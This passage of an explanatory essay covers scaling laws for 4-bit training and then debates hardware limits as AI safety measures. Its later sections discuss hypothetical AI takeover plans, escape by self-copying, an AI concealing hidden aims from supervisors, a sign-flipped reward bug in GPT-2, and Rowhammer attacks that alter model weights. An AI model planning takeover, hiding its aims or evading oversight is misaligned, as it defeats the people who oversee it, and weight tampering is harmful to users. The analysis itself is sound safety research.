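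Developers often train models this heavily, well past the roughly 20 tokens per parameter that gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, because a small, heavily trained model is cheaper to run. Meta trained Llama-3-8B on about 2,000 tokens per parameter. Rounding probably damages such models more because longer training packs more information into each weight, leaving less room for error, though Kumar and colleagues call their more detailed theories speculative. The effect appeared with all three methods they tried, simple rounding and the more sophisticated GPTQ and AWQ, so a better method might delay it but probably wouldn't remove it.

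A model trained in low precision loses less performance when a developer rounds it further, because it has already trained with rounding noise. Low-precision training also reduces the model's effective size, but the benefit outweighed this harm. The overtraining effect is therefore an argument against rounding only after training, and it helps explain why DeepSeek used quantization-aware training for its 4-bit weights.

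### Later laws

Later researchers agreed that using fewer bits worsens model performance by a predictable amount, but they disagreed with Kumar and colleagues, and with each other, about how this effect grows.

*Scaling Laws for Floating-Point Quantization Training* (2025), from Tencent and several universities, used 366 runs to study the floating-point formats that developers actually train in. Its formula leaves the parameter count alone and adds a penalty to the loss:

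penalty = (D^β / N^α) × log₂(block size) / [γ × (exponent bits + 0.5)^3.19 × (mantissa bits + 0.5)^2.95]

Exponent bits matter slightly more than mantissa bits, and smaller blocks reduce the penalty. The penalty also rises steeply with data, so a low-precision model has a critical amount of data even during training. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the Tencent team estimated this amount at 1,730 trillion tokens in BF16, 27 trillion in FP8 and 0.4 trillion in FP4. Larger compute budgets mean more data, so the best precision rises with the budget, but it stays between 4 and 8 bits across the budgets the team considered.

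Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training*, studied models trained with both weights and activations in 4 bits. They ran 268 experiments on models of 74 to 595 million parameters and fitted

penalty = 0.158 × D^0.0745 × (log₂ of the block size)^0.778 / N^0.219

Here too the penalty falls with model size and rises with training data, but the rise is much slower. Increasing the data from 10 to 100 billion tokens raised the penalty by 22% on average, whereas under the Tencent formula it would more than triple. Chen and colleagues also traced much of the activation error to the input to the second layer of each feed-forward block, where outliers are common. Keeping that input in 8 bits reduced the activation error to about the level of the weight error.

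Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, offered a theoretical explanation for the different formulas. They analysed a linear model, which is simple enough for proofs. Integer rounding uses equal steps, so its error is as large for small numbers as for big ones. In their analysis, this error shrinks the effective size of the model, as in Kumar and colleagues' law. Floating-point rounding uses smaller steps for smaller numbers, so it preserves small signals and leaves the effective size unchanged. Both kinds of rounding act like a loss of training data and add a separate error.

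FP4 is a floating-point format, but its smallest magnitudes are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, which are equally spaced, so it behaves like an integer format for small numbers. Chen and colleagues found that 4-bit integers and FP4 gave practically the same loss when the blocks were small. The theory's reassuring result about floating-point numbers may therefore apply well to FP8 but only partly to FP4.

### How the predictions held up

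All three empirical laws were derived from models with well under 1 billion parameters, so the later 4-bit runs are a good test of them. The most useful run is NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter model, trained on 10 trillion tokens with numbers grouped in blocks of 16, because NVIDIA also trained a matching model in 8-bit precision. The table shows each law extrapolated to the 4-bit model.

| Law | Effect of ten times more data on the 4-bit penalty | Predicted loss gap |
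|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | none | 1.8% |
| *Scaling Laws for Floating-Point Quantization Training* | multiplies it by 3.3 | 5.4% |
| Chen and colleagues | multiplies it by 1.2 | 1.2% |
| Observed | | slightly above 1.5% |

The Tencent formula makes the worst prediction. It puts the critical amount of data for this model, beyond which the loss should rise, at about 1.2 trillion tokens. NVIDIA trained on eight times that many tokens, and the loss did not rise. One possible reason is that the Tencent runs rounded every number to the nearest value, whereas NVIDIA used stochastic rounding for the gradients. The Tencent runs also ended at 100 billion tokens, so applying the formula to NVIDIA's run means extrapolating to a hundred times as much data.

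Chen and colleagues' formula and Kumar and colleagues' both come surprisingly close, though this is partly luck. Neither law accounts for NVIDIA's choices to keep 16% of the linear layers in BF16, which reduces the gap, and to round the gradients, which increases it. Still, the laws correctly predicted a small, lasting penalty at 4 bits.

The prediction that 7 to 8 bits is the best choice is less well supported. In the table of effective sizes, most of the loss at 4 bits comes from the activations, whose factor is only 0.33. Kumar and colleagues used a single scale for each whole array of activations, so one outlier could push thousands of other values towards zero. Block scaling is designed to prevent this. If it made activations as robust as weights, the effective share at 4 bits would rise from 0.19 to 0.40, and a 4-bit model would have an effective size of 1.6 billion parameters for the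 same compute, nearly as good as 8 bits. That assumption is optimistic, because activations were still more sensitive than weights in Kumar and colleagues' tests when both had equally fine scales. But the calculation shows that the best precision depends on how engineers round numbers, and can change as their methods do.

Larger models may lose less from low precision. *Rethinking Shrinkage Bias in LLM FP4 Pretraining* (2026) fitted a scaling law to mixture-of-experts models of 10 to 324 million parameters and found that the gap between FP4 and BF16 shrank as training compute increased. Its longer runs, on models of up to 124 billion parameters, still had a measurable gap.

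### The layers that stay in 16 bits

The best evidence for a lower limit on precision comes from engineers who were trying to remove it. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) compared recent methods for 4-bit training on two models, each trained on up to 1 trillion tokens. One was a dense model with 8 billion parameters, all used for every token. The other was a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are used for each token. Most of the team works at NVIDIA, which would benefit from a recipe that used 4 bits everywhere.

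They started from NVIDIA's 2025 recipe and added improvements one at a time. The largest gain came from a step that combined two changes. It replaced stochastic rounding with MS-EDEN, which randomly mixes the numbers in a group, rounds them, and then corrects the scale of each block. Like stochastic rounding, MS-EDEN has no bias on average, but it adds less noise. For the remaining numbers in the backward pass, the step allowed a choice between 4 and 6 as each block's largest value, a method NVIDIA also used when it compressed Nemotron 3 Ultra. The team called the complete recipe Mosaic.

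Even with Mosaic, the 8-billion-parameter model diverged after 300 billion tokens when every layer was in 4 bits. Keeping the last 15% of the network in BF16 prevented this. With this change, the loss after 1 trillion tokens was less than 1.2% above that of BF16 training for the 8-billion-parameter model and less than 0.81% above it for the mixture-of-experts model. These gaps were 0.24 and 0.36 percentage points smaller, respectively, than with NVIDIA's 2025 recipe. When the team put all layers of the mixture-of-experts model in 4 bits, the gap kept growing throughout training, whichever technique they used in the backward pass.

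Agrusa and colleagues suspect that 4 bits can't represent what the last layers need, because techniques that reduce or balance out the error didn't help enough. The divergence fits that explanation but doesn't prove it. They report the divergence for one model and one recipe, and another number format might behave differently.

Some evidence suggests that a different FP4 format could remove the need to keep the final layers in 16-bit precision. Hu, Luschi and Balanca (2026), in *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining*, trained the same type of 8-billion-parameter model with FP4 in all the internal linear layers that could use it. Their block scales had an extra exponent bit, which gave them a wider range. The model finished with a lower loss than one trained with NVIDIA's standard recipe, which keeps the final layers in BF16. If this result holds up, the final layers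 needed a wider range in their block scales rather than 16-bit numbers. But the run simulated the format in software and ended at nearly 190 billion tokens, too early to rule out later divergence, since Agrusa and colleagues' model had not yet diverged at 300 billion.

A short training run can reveal a recipe that fails immediately, but not one that fails late. In Agrusa and colleagues' comparison, the ranking of the recipes didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker recipes often looked better at first. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (2026) reports gaps below 1% for a 4-bit format on models of 8 and 30 billion parameters, but after only 50 billion tokens.

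Test scores are even worse at detecting small differences. Agrusa and colleagues trained each model three times with the same recipe, and the loss varied by less than 0.1%. But the 8-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU-Pro varied by almost 10% of its value, and scores on coding tests varied by around 6%. The 12-billion-parameter model's shortfall in code was about 5%, which is within that range and supports NVIDIA's suspicion that the shortfall was noise.

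Precision matters more in some parts of the calculation than in others. In a 430-million-parameter model, *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (2026) found that using NVFP4 only in the backward pass raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.72%, while using it only in the forward pass raised it by at least 0.94%. This agrees with NVIDIA's finding that switching just the forward pass back to BF16 closed most of the gap. Using higher precision in the last layers may also reduce the loss without slowing training much. In *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026), keeping the last 4 of 32 blocks of layers in BF16 was associated with a loss 0.87% above the BF16 run, compared with 1.34% when those blocks were not kept in BF16, and training was only about 2% slower.

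### When removing bits stops paying

Because large models improve slowly with size, a loss gap of about 1% can represent a lot of parameters. On the loss curve that Chen and colleagues fitted, a 1.2% higher loss for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens is equivalent to shrinking the model to about 5.6 billion parameters. To close that gap, a developer would need about 43% more parameters and therefore about 43% more computation. This is an extrapolation from models with less than 1 billion parameters, but it roughly agrees with the estimate from NVIDIA's runs, in which closing a gap of one percentage point took about a third more training.

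Suppose 15% of the multiplication in 4-bit training stays in BF16 and the rest runs four to six times as fast. The multiplication then takes 29 to 36% as long as it would entirely in BF16. Adding 43% to make up the loss gap raises this to between 42 and 52%. Training in 8 bits takes about 50% as long, if compute is proportional to bits as Kumar and colleagues assume, and has almost no loss gap to make up. Going from 16 bits to 8 therefore halves the time, while going from 8 to 4 saves at most a sixth of the remaining time and possibly nothing. Actual savings would differ because training involves much besides multiplication.

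Training in 4 bits looks better for larger models. With the mixture-of-experts model's gap of 0.81%, it would save 7 to 25% compared with 8-bit training. It would save more with the gaps of around 0.3% that NVIDIA measured early in the training of Nemotron 3 Ultra. These figures suggest that 4-bit training is close to breaking even for models of around 10 billion parameters and is already worthwhile for the largest ones, at least in the layers that tolerate it.

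Going below 4 bits would be harder to justify. Once most of the multiplication runs in 4 bits, the layers left in BF16, which a coarser format would not speed up, account for 40 to 50% of the remaining multiplication time. A 2-bit format that ran twice as fast as FP4 would therefore shorten that time by only about a quarter. It would be worthwhile only if it raised the loss by less than about one percentage point more, and FP4, with four times as many values, already raises the loss by about that much at 8 billion parameters.

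## The view that limiting hardware deliberately would reduce risk

People who fear that AI will become too capable to control may welcome a loss of capability. Several writers on AI safety have considered deliberately weakening AI systems by restricting their hardware's memory, speed or total computing power. These writers don't propose lower numerical precision or less reliable chips, although parts of their reasoning could support both.

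### Artificial stupidity

In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) call an AI "artificially stupid" at a task if its developers have deliberately limited it to match human ability. They recommend such limits for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities, because people could lose control of one that greatly exceeded them. They took the idea from video games, where developers make an enemy miss its first shot to give the player a chance, and from chatbots, which can pass more easily for a person if they make typing errors.

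Their hardware limits start from estimates of what the brain can do.

| Resource | Estimate for a person | Proposed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term storage | at most 10¹⁵ bits | about 10⁷ bits, and never more than 10 gigabytes |
| Working memory | about seven items | two or three pointers to stored items |
| Processing delay | up to 100 milliseconds for a complex image | an artificial delay that grows with the complexity of the input |
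| Operations per second | at most 10¹⁷ | no more than a person performs |

The storage limit is far below the estimate for the brain because Trazzi and Yampolskiy think an AGI could store knowledge more compactly. They rely on Alan Turing's suggestion from 1950 that 10 million bits, just over a megabyte, might be enough for a machine to pass as human in conversation. Their upper figure of 10 gigabytes is close to the size of English Wikipedia as compressed text, which they don't want an AGI to have always available. They suggest basing the delay on Hick's law, a finding from psychology that the time people take to decide rises with the information content of the choice. Choosing among eight equally likely options (3 bits) would add three times the delay of choosing between two (1 bit).

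The two storage figures are too far apart to give much guidance. Microsoft's ternary model with 2 billion parameters is far from an AGI, yet it needs 0.4 gigabytes, over 300 times Turing's figure. A cap in bytes would also push developers towards low precision, because a model that uses fewer bits per parameter can fit more parameters under the cap.

Trazzi and Yampolskiy also want to build in human biases. They expect the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long a task will take, to stop an AGI from successfully planning a takeover. They expect functional fixedness, the habit of using things only for their usual purpose, to keep it from hacking. This is the weakest part of the proposal. Plenty of people prone to the planning fallacy have staged successful coups. Trazzi and Yampolskiy also hope a confirmation bias would strengthen an AGI's belief that it should help humans.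 It might, but only if the AGI already held that belief. If it believed the opposite, the bias would strengthen that belief instead. They warn that some of the biases can cause irrational behaviour and call for caution.

The paper never proposes rounding an AI's numbers more coarsely or letting its hardware make more errors. It discusses deliberate mistakes only as a technique for chatbots and games. The biases are consistent tendencies in software, unlike random faults.

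They also concede that the proposal has several weaknesses. Hardware limits alone are insufficient, because a slow system could still reason better than any person, its algorithms might be more efficient than the brain's, and it might buy more computing power online. They would therefore forbid it to change its own code or hardware, but they admit that this could be very difficult and might conflict with keeping the system open to correction. An AI under such heavy constraints might not be generally intelligent. The design also assumes that the first AGI will imitate the brain with neural networks, and it offers no way to build a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Because the limits apply to one system at a time, thousands of human-level copies working together could still outdo their supervisors.

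### Stunting and hardware ceilings

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had considered similar limits, which he called "stunting", in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to John Danaher's summary for the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, a developer could stunt an AI with slow hardware, less memory or less data. Bostrom argued that an AI with too many restrictions is just another piece of unintelligent software, while one with too few can get around them. Restricting its data is no more dependable, because a very intelligent system might infer a lot about the world from facts that seem to be only about, say, peptide chemistry.

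In *Superintelligence 13*, a set of notes and comments from an online reading group for the book, readers discussed how to balance safety against usefulness. One thought that limiting each skill separately would make this easier. Another preferred to slow communication between all the parts of a system, arguing that sedatives disable a person more reliably than a stroke, which can leave someone able to work out how to phone for help. Coarsely rounding every number would resemble the sedative and, like it, would weaken useful abilities along with dangerous ones.

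Competition is also a problem, according to the notes, because if a careful developer stunts its AI, a less careful one can overtake it with an AI that has no such limits. Stunting then only gains time, much as a slowdown in research would, although the notes add that a limited AI might still help people reach a more stable situation.

A ceiling on everyone's hardware would avoid this problem, if governments could enforce it. Cogliati (2025) suggests returning to roughly the computers of 1985. He calculates that an AGI is very unlikely to gain independence from people on a machine with less than 2 megabytes of rewritable storage. A computer with 512 kilobytes of memory and two 720-kilobyte floppy disks has 1,952 kilobytes, just under that limit. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence, has suggested much higher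 thresholds. It would restrict chips made with 28-nanometre or finer manufacturing processes, and hardware that performs 15,840 trillion operations per second or more. That is about a sixth of the upper estimate of the brain's speed that Trazzi and Yampolskiy use.

These proposals differ so widely because people know little about the hardware an AGI would need. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes (2023) estimated a 75% chance that a single high-end consumer machine of the time could run a human-level AGI, assuming that someone knew how to build one and had spent a few years making it efficient. If he is right, a hardware limit strict enough to prevent any AGI would also have to prohibit many home computers. Cogliati thinks MIRI chose its thresholds to prevent superintelligence, not AGI.

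Cogliati also argues that lowering a hardware ceiling could make the world less safe. In *The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap* he compares the least hardware that can run any AGI with the least that can run an ethical one, meaning an AGI that can correctly choose actions that don't harm others. Someone could take the smallest ethical AGI and delete the parts that work out whether its actions would hurt anyone. What remained would be smaller and still an AGI. The ethical minimum is therefore probably higher, and under a ceiling that falls between the two, any AGI that someone builds will be unethical.

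How much this matters depends on probabilities that the argument leaves open. Let a be the chance that someone builds an AGI under a ceiling in the gap, b the chance under a higher ceiling or none, and s the chance that an AGI built in the second case is ethical. The ceiling in the gap increases the overall risk only if

a > b × (1 − s)

Cogliati uses 10% as an example for s, which means a ceiling does no harm if it lowers the chance of an AGI by at least a tenth of what it would otherwise be. He also thinks more computing power makes AGI more likely, so a strict ceiling could easily lower the chance by more than that. One commenter went further, arguing that the chance of an ethical superintelligence arising at random is infinitesimal, in which case a ceiling in the gap loses nothing.

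The deletion argument also doesn't establish how much more computing it takes to check for harm than to act without checking. If the difference is small, few hardware ceilings would prevent checking while still allowing action. The objection is strongest against a ceiling that barely delays AGI while removing most of the spare capacity for making it safe.

### Mortal computation

A different sort of hardware limit would make AI systems hard to copy. Geoffrey Hinton has described hardware with this property in several lectures. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton (2023) notes that a digital model can run on any suitable computer, so it survives the loss of any one machine. An analog computer represents numbers by physical quantities such as voltages, and no two analog chips behave exactly alike. A learning method could exploit the peculiarities of one chip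 and use very little power, but what the system learned would work only on that chip and would be lost when the chip failed.

Hinton calls such computation mortal. A machine of this kind can pass on its knowledge only if a younger machine learns to imitate its outputs, which is slow. Digital copies can share what they learn far more efficiently by averaging the changes to their weights. MIT Sloan quotes Hinton as saying, "Whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it." If a thousand copies each study a different million documents, every copy can benefit from all billion.

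In these lectures, Hinton uses the contrast to show which kind of machine learns better and doesn't present analog hardware as a safety measure. The abstract of an earlier lecture, in the Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Two Paths to Intelligence* (2023), likewise gives low power use as the attraction of analog computing. Hinton concludes from the comparison that digital AI may soon be much more intelligent than people, and that the most urgent research question is how to ensure it never wants to take control. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, reported his August 2025 suggestion that companies give AI "maternal instincts", which also concerns an AI's motives and not its hardware.

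Someone could use this observation to propose that AI systems be required to run on mortal hardware. A system then couldn't escape by copying itself to another computer, and a dangerous skill learned by one machine wouldn't immediately spread to thousands. But in *Mortal Computation* (2023), Ororbia and Friston argue that AGI may need this kind of computing, so requiring it could direct research towards more capable systems. Low power use would also make large numbers of these systems cheap to run. Safety testing would be harder too, because every machine would need its own tests, whereas developers can now test one copy of a model and release others with the same weights.

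Low precision doesn't make a model mortal, meaning tied to the hardware it learned on. A 4-bit model is as easy to copy as a 16-bit one because digital rounding follows the same rule on every chip that implements the format, and it is easier to move because it is smaller. Analog systems are hard to copy because errors differ from chip to chip and each system has learned to depend on the errors of its own chip.

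### A reconstructed case for imprecise or unreliable chips

None of these writers argues that lower numerical precision or less reliable chips would make AI safer, but a case for this can be reconstructed from their arguments. The case is that imprecision limits an AI's capability, errors make long plans fail, and faults expose a dangerous system while it is still weak.

The claim about skill has some support from the scaling laws, in which a model with less precise numbers performs like a smaller one. But a developer can compensate by making the model larger, and at 4 bits, faster multiplication saves more time than the extra size adds. A rule that forced everyone down to 4 bits would therefore hardly slow anyone. A limit of 2 or 3 bits would slow developers more, but they could still compensate by using more computing power. It would cap capability only if governments also limited the total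 amount of computing, and that second limit would then account for most of the effect.

The claim about long plans rests on simple arithmetic. If every step of a plan fails independently with probability p, and one failure ruins the plan, then

probability that a plan of n steps succeeds = (1 − p)^n

With an error rate of 1% per step, a plan of 100 steps succeeds 37% of the time and a plan of 1,000 steps about 0.004% of the time. A takeover would presumably take many steps, so even a small error rate might prevent it. Trazzi and Yampolskiy hope for a similar effect from the planning fallacy, although that is a consistent misjudgement rather than a random error.

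The formula assumes that the AI never notices a mistake. If it caught and repaired 99% of its errors, the effective error rate would fall from 1% to 0.01% per step, and the 1,000-step plan would succeed 90% of the time. The AI could also try more than once. At an error rate of 0.5% per step, a single attempt at 1,000 steps has about a 0.7% chance of success, but at least one of a thousand independent attempts would almost certainly succeed. Useful projects have many steps too, so an error rate high enough to block a takeover would also block most of the long tasks people want capable AI to do. Developers would therefore have a strong incentive to remove the errors, and a system reliable enough to do those tasks could also carry out a long harmful plan.

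The third claim is that faults expose a dangerous system early, since repeated failures might at least alert people to what the AI was attempting. This claim has the most developed argument behind it.

### The argument from early failure

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so giving it to her turns a few broken bones into a fatal accident. The three philosophers argue that safety measures for AI may work in the same way. Their argument has four premises:

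1. A safety failure will occur at some point.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result will be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. If you expect an action to make things worse, you shouldn't do it.

Cappelen and colleagues give an apparently sound argument that people shouldn't make AI safer, a conclusion most people will find repugnant. They offer it as a puzzle and challenge readers to say which premise is false.

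They consider several replies and think all of them face serious difficulties. An optimistic reply is to reject the first premise and say that safety will improve faster than danger grows. They answer that safety depends on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect safety takes fine control, which destruction doesn't need. Even if safety and danger were evenly matched on average, a brief imbalance could cause a disaster. Another reply is to accept that failures will happen and try to limit the damage. They answer that such measures depend on the same fallible people, and that undoing harm is usually harder than causing it.

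Applied to reliability, the argument is that dependable chips let AI become more powerful before something goes wrong, so faulty chips should cause an earlier and milder failure. However, Cappelen and colleagues define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. People usually notice a chip fault after much less harm, such as a crashed program or a page of nonsense, and a fault of that kind doesn't satisfy the third premise. For the argument to apply as written, the faulty chips would have to cause a disaster, which makes them a questionable safety measure.

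A fault is mainly evidence about the chip, which weakens the milder argument that faults could serve as warnings. If an AI behaves badly because of a flipped bit, its developers will replace the hardware and carry on, and they will learn little about what the AI would do on a working machine. A fault would reveal a hidden aim only if it disrupted the AI's concealment and left the aim visible. That could happen, but there is no obvious reason to expect it often. Trazzi and Yampolskiy suggest the more direct method of showing supervisors which processes an AI is running and how much computing power each one uses, and preventing the AI from erasing the logs.

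An early failure also helps only if it changes what happens later. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a terrorist who plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000. Saving the village makes the first successful attack larger, but it still saves 2,000 lives if the other attacks will happen anyway. Sacrificing the village could be better only if its destruction made people careful enough to lower the chance of both later attacks by about half a percentage point, because 2,000 is roughly 0.5% of 430,000. That low threshold is the best argument for early failures, since a warning doesn't need to be very effective to justify the harm it does if later disasters would be hundreds of times worse. But a failure that is too mild may change nothing. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, where they admit they have no decisive answer to someone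 who thinks that only a severe first failure would end AI development for good.

The randomness of hardware faults causes another difficulty. Cappelen and colleagues point out that when damage rises steeply with power, spreading failures over a wider range of times increases the expected damage, even if the average time stays the same. Suppose the damage is the square of an AI's power. A failure that always comes at power 5 causes damage of 25. If it comes at power 1 or power 9 with equal probability, the average power is still 5, but the average damage is (1 + 81)/2 = 41. With faulty chips, some systems would fail early and others only after they had become very powerful. To reduce the expected damage, the faults would have to bring the average failure forward by enough to outweigh this effect.

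The argument better supports a ceiling on computing power than the use of unreliable chips, and Cappelen and colleagues list hardware restrictions among its possible policy consequences. A ceiling stops AI systems from becoming more capable, whereas unreliable chips make failures more likely at every level of capability, including the highest.

Making hardware less reliable to hold back a dangerous AI would also make it harder to keep a well-behaved one from going wrong. In *The Control Problem*, a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant claimed that an AI with good aims could build a successor with enough error-correcting codes to stay uncorrupted until the end of the universe. Another replied that error correction can't guarantee this across all the levels at which a system operates. They disagreed about whether error correction would work, but both assumed that an AI with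 good aims would need it.

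## The view that imprecise or faulty hardware adds risk

One reason for holding the fourth view is that even an AI with good aims may need error correction to keep them, so weakening its hardware could make it more dangerous as well as less capable. Other reasons concern who can run a powerful model, who can tamper with one, and whether outsiders can check what a developer did. In most of these arguments, imprecise arithmetic matters less than it first seems to.

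### Large models on small machines

With lower-precision numbers, people can buy more capability for the same money and run models that would otherwise need a data centre. Memory often limits what someone can run at home, and rounding saves memory even where it no longer saves much training time. Under Kumar and colleagues' scaling law, a model with 4-bit weights keeps about 70% of its effective parameters if nothing else is rounded. The same memory holds four times as many weights at 4 bits as at 16, so the user gets 4 × 0.70 = 2.8 times the effective parameters. At 3 bits, the user gets about 3.0 times as many as at 16.

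Li (2026), in *DeepInfer-Mac*, took this a long way in October 2026 by running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a mixture-of-experts model with 748.5 billion weights, on a MacBook Air with 24 gigabytes of memory. The number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by 8, gives the bytes that the weights need:

| Bits per weight | Memory for 748.5 billion weights |
|---|---|
| 16 | 1,497 gigabytes |
| 4 | 374 gigabytes |
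| 2 | 187 gigabytes |

Even at 2 bits per weight, the model is nearly eight times too big for the laptop's memory, and fitting it in would take about a quarter of a bit. But each token uses only 240 of the model's 15,360 experts, so Li kept about 8 gigabytes of constantly used weights in memory, left the rest on the solid-state drive and loaded experts as the model needed them.

Low precision was still necessary. A 16-bit version wouldn't have fitted on the 1-terabyte drive, and the laptop would have had to read about 71 megabytes for each expert. An expert takes 19.9 megabytes at 4 bits and 15.5 at 3 bits, which Li used for many of them. DeepSeek had already released the experts in 4 bits, so most of the saving came from its choice of format. Li's version takes up about 362 gigabytes, or slightly under 4 bits per weight.

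The model is very slow, generating 0.21 to 0.72 tokens per second on three short requests. At that speed, a 1,000-token answer takes 23 to 79 minutes. With a prompt of 3,764 tokens, the first token took more than five minutes. The model did find an access code that Li had hidden in that prompt, and it produced explanations in English and Chinese and a Python function. But Li didn't establish how much the extra rounding reduced the model's capability, and says that doing so needs a broader comparison with the original model.

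The danger here comes from access, which imprecision only makes easier. A model that needed as few resources in exact arithmetic would spread just as widely. The developer's decision to publish the weights also matters more than the number of bits, because anyone who can download the weights can rent a server and run the model far faster than on a laptop. The laptop adds privacy, since no cloud company can see what the user is doing or cut them off. A rule that restricted only specialised AI chips would not cover the laptop either. For now, though, a long automated task of a million tokens would take Li's laptop 16 to 55 days.

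### A reversed goal

A random error usually makes a system work badly, but a reversed sign could make it work well at the opposite of its purpose. Ziegler and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, described a case of this at OpenAI. They were training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue stories in a positive and happy way. People chose the best of several continuations, a second model learned to predict their choices, and the team trained GPT-2 to maximize

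r − β × KL

where r is the predicted rating, KL measures how far GPT-2's output has drifted from that of the original model, and β sets the penalty for drifting. Without the penalty, the model ends up writing gibberish that happens to score well.

A change to the code then flipped the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced incoherent text. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, and the combined effect was that training favoured low ratings while still punishing drift:

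−r − β × KL

The model now learned to write the worst-rated text that still read like ordinary English. Raters had instructions to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, so the model soon wrote only that, even when the story's opening was innocent.

The model stayed fluent because the reversed objective still favored text that was likely under the original GPT-2. The best possible policy for the intended objective gives each continuation a probability proportional to its probability under the original GPT-2, multiplied by e^(r/β). Reversing the reward changes only this factor, which becomes e^(−r/β). Suppose two continuations in good English start out equally likely, with ratings of +1 and −1, and β is 0.5. The intended objective makes the good one e⁴, or about 55, times as likely as the bad one, and the reversed objective inverts that ratio.

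The team was asleep during the run and noticed the problem only after training had finished. Ziegler and colleagues suggested a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which would have let any rater stop the run.

This was a software error, not a rounding error. Rounding can turn a small number into zero, but it can't turn a positive number into a negative one. It can give the difference between two sums the wrong sign, but only if that difference was close to zero. A hardware fault can flip a sign, because the sign is a single bit, but most such faults would reverse only one number in one step, and GPT-2 trained on 2 million sample continuations. To reproduce the bug, a fault would have to change a value or an instruction that every step uses, and go unnoticed.

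Yudkowsky (2017), in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, imagined an AGI with an exact description, V, of everything people value, and a cosmic ray that flips the sign of its goal. He thinks most simple goals would lead a powerful AGI to kill everyone. An AGI that maximized −V would instead try to bring about whatever people consider worst, which could be worse than death. He calls this a hyperexistential risk. It exists only because the AGI has such a good description of human values, so specifying its goal better would make a reversal more harmful.

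Yudkowsky explains why adding a decoy, W, to the AGI's goal, V, would not solve this problem. W would rate some trivial event, such as someone writing a particular string of characters on a piece of paper, as the worst possible outcome. If a fault reversed the combined goal V + W, the AGI would fill the universe with those pieces of paper, which is no worse than extinction. But even before any fault, the AGI could see that the event would happen on a large scale only because of the decoy, so it would leave the decoy out when it designed a successor. The decoy would also be useless if the fault reversed V alone.

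He prefers never to give an early AGI a full description of human values. It could instead have a limited task and a general rule against side effects its operators haven't approved. It would then lack the information to work out what people dread most, even if the sign of its goal were flipped.

The GPT-2 bug persuaded some people that this sort of accident could really happen. In an online discussion, *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, the first participant argued that such an accident could hardly be astronomically unlikely when a leading AI company had already made a very similar error. The main reply was that developers would notice the misbehaviour and switch the system off. One participant estimated that an AI trained from scratch on a reversed objective had less than a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone before anyone noticed a problem, and said that,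 in their experience, such systems usually failed to learn anything. Another pointed out that almost everything else about the AGI, including its description of human values, would have to be nearly perfect for the outcome to be as bad as Yudkowsky feared.

Others weren't reassured, because an AI might learn faster than people expect, its developers might be careless or in a race, or the flip might happen after training. One participant lowered their estimate from roughly 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 30,000, but another replied that even this was far too high for such an outcome. People also disagreed about whether to act on a one-in-a-million estimate if someone chose it only because they were reluctant to name a smaller number. Anyone who did so would have to act on almost any story with high enough stakes.

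The one-in-a-million estimate applies to an AI that starts from nothing, but GPT-2 could already write, so the reversed reward produced fluent text. Developers still pretrain language models before training them on rewards, so the estimate understates the risk of their methods. After training, however, there is no obvious sign to flip, because a language model's goals, so far as it has any, depend on billions of weights rather than one stored number. The danger is therefore greatest during training, when people can look at the output and an automatic alarm is easy to add. An AGI with an explicit formula for its goal would be more vulnerable to a flipped sign, but a mistake in the formula itself would be at least as great a worry.

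### Memory faults that an attacker causes

An attacker who can cause hardware faults may be able to aim them where they do the most damage. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program accesses some memory cells so often that neighbouring cells lose charge and their bits flip, even though the program has no permission to change them. Researchers had studied this for years in ordinary computer memory, but Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to do it on a separate graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI models. They caused eight bit flips on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. Flipping a single bit in one weight cut the accuracy of image-recognition models by 56 to 80%.

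The flip did so much damage because it hit the highest exponent bit of an FP16 number, where a flip can turn 0.5 into 32,768. Lower precision limits the size of such changes, and the largest a flip can make to an FP4 value, before scaling, is from 6 to −6. A flip in the highest exponent bit of a block's shared scale would do more harm, usually multiplying or dividing the block's numbers by 256 in NVFP4 and by 2¹²⁸ in MXFP4.

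Lin and colleagues assumed that the card's error correction was off. Error correction stores extra bits with the data, and on these cards it can repair one flipped bit in a piece of data and detect two. NVIDIA recommended switching it on, which slows the card by roughly 10%, according to Sims's *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs*. Later attacks did more than corrupt a model. *GPUBreach*, from heise online, describes April 2026 research in which a program on the GPU could take over the whole computer. The attacker could then copy a model or alter its weights directly, which is a more serious threat than a loss of accuracy.

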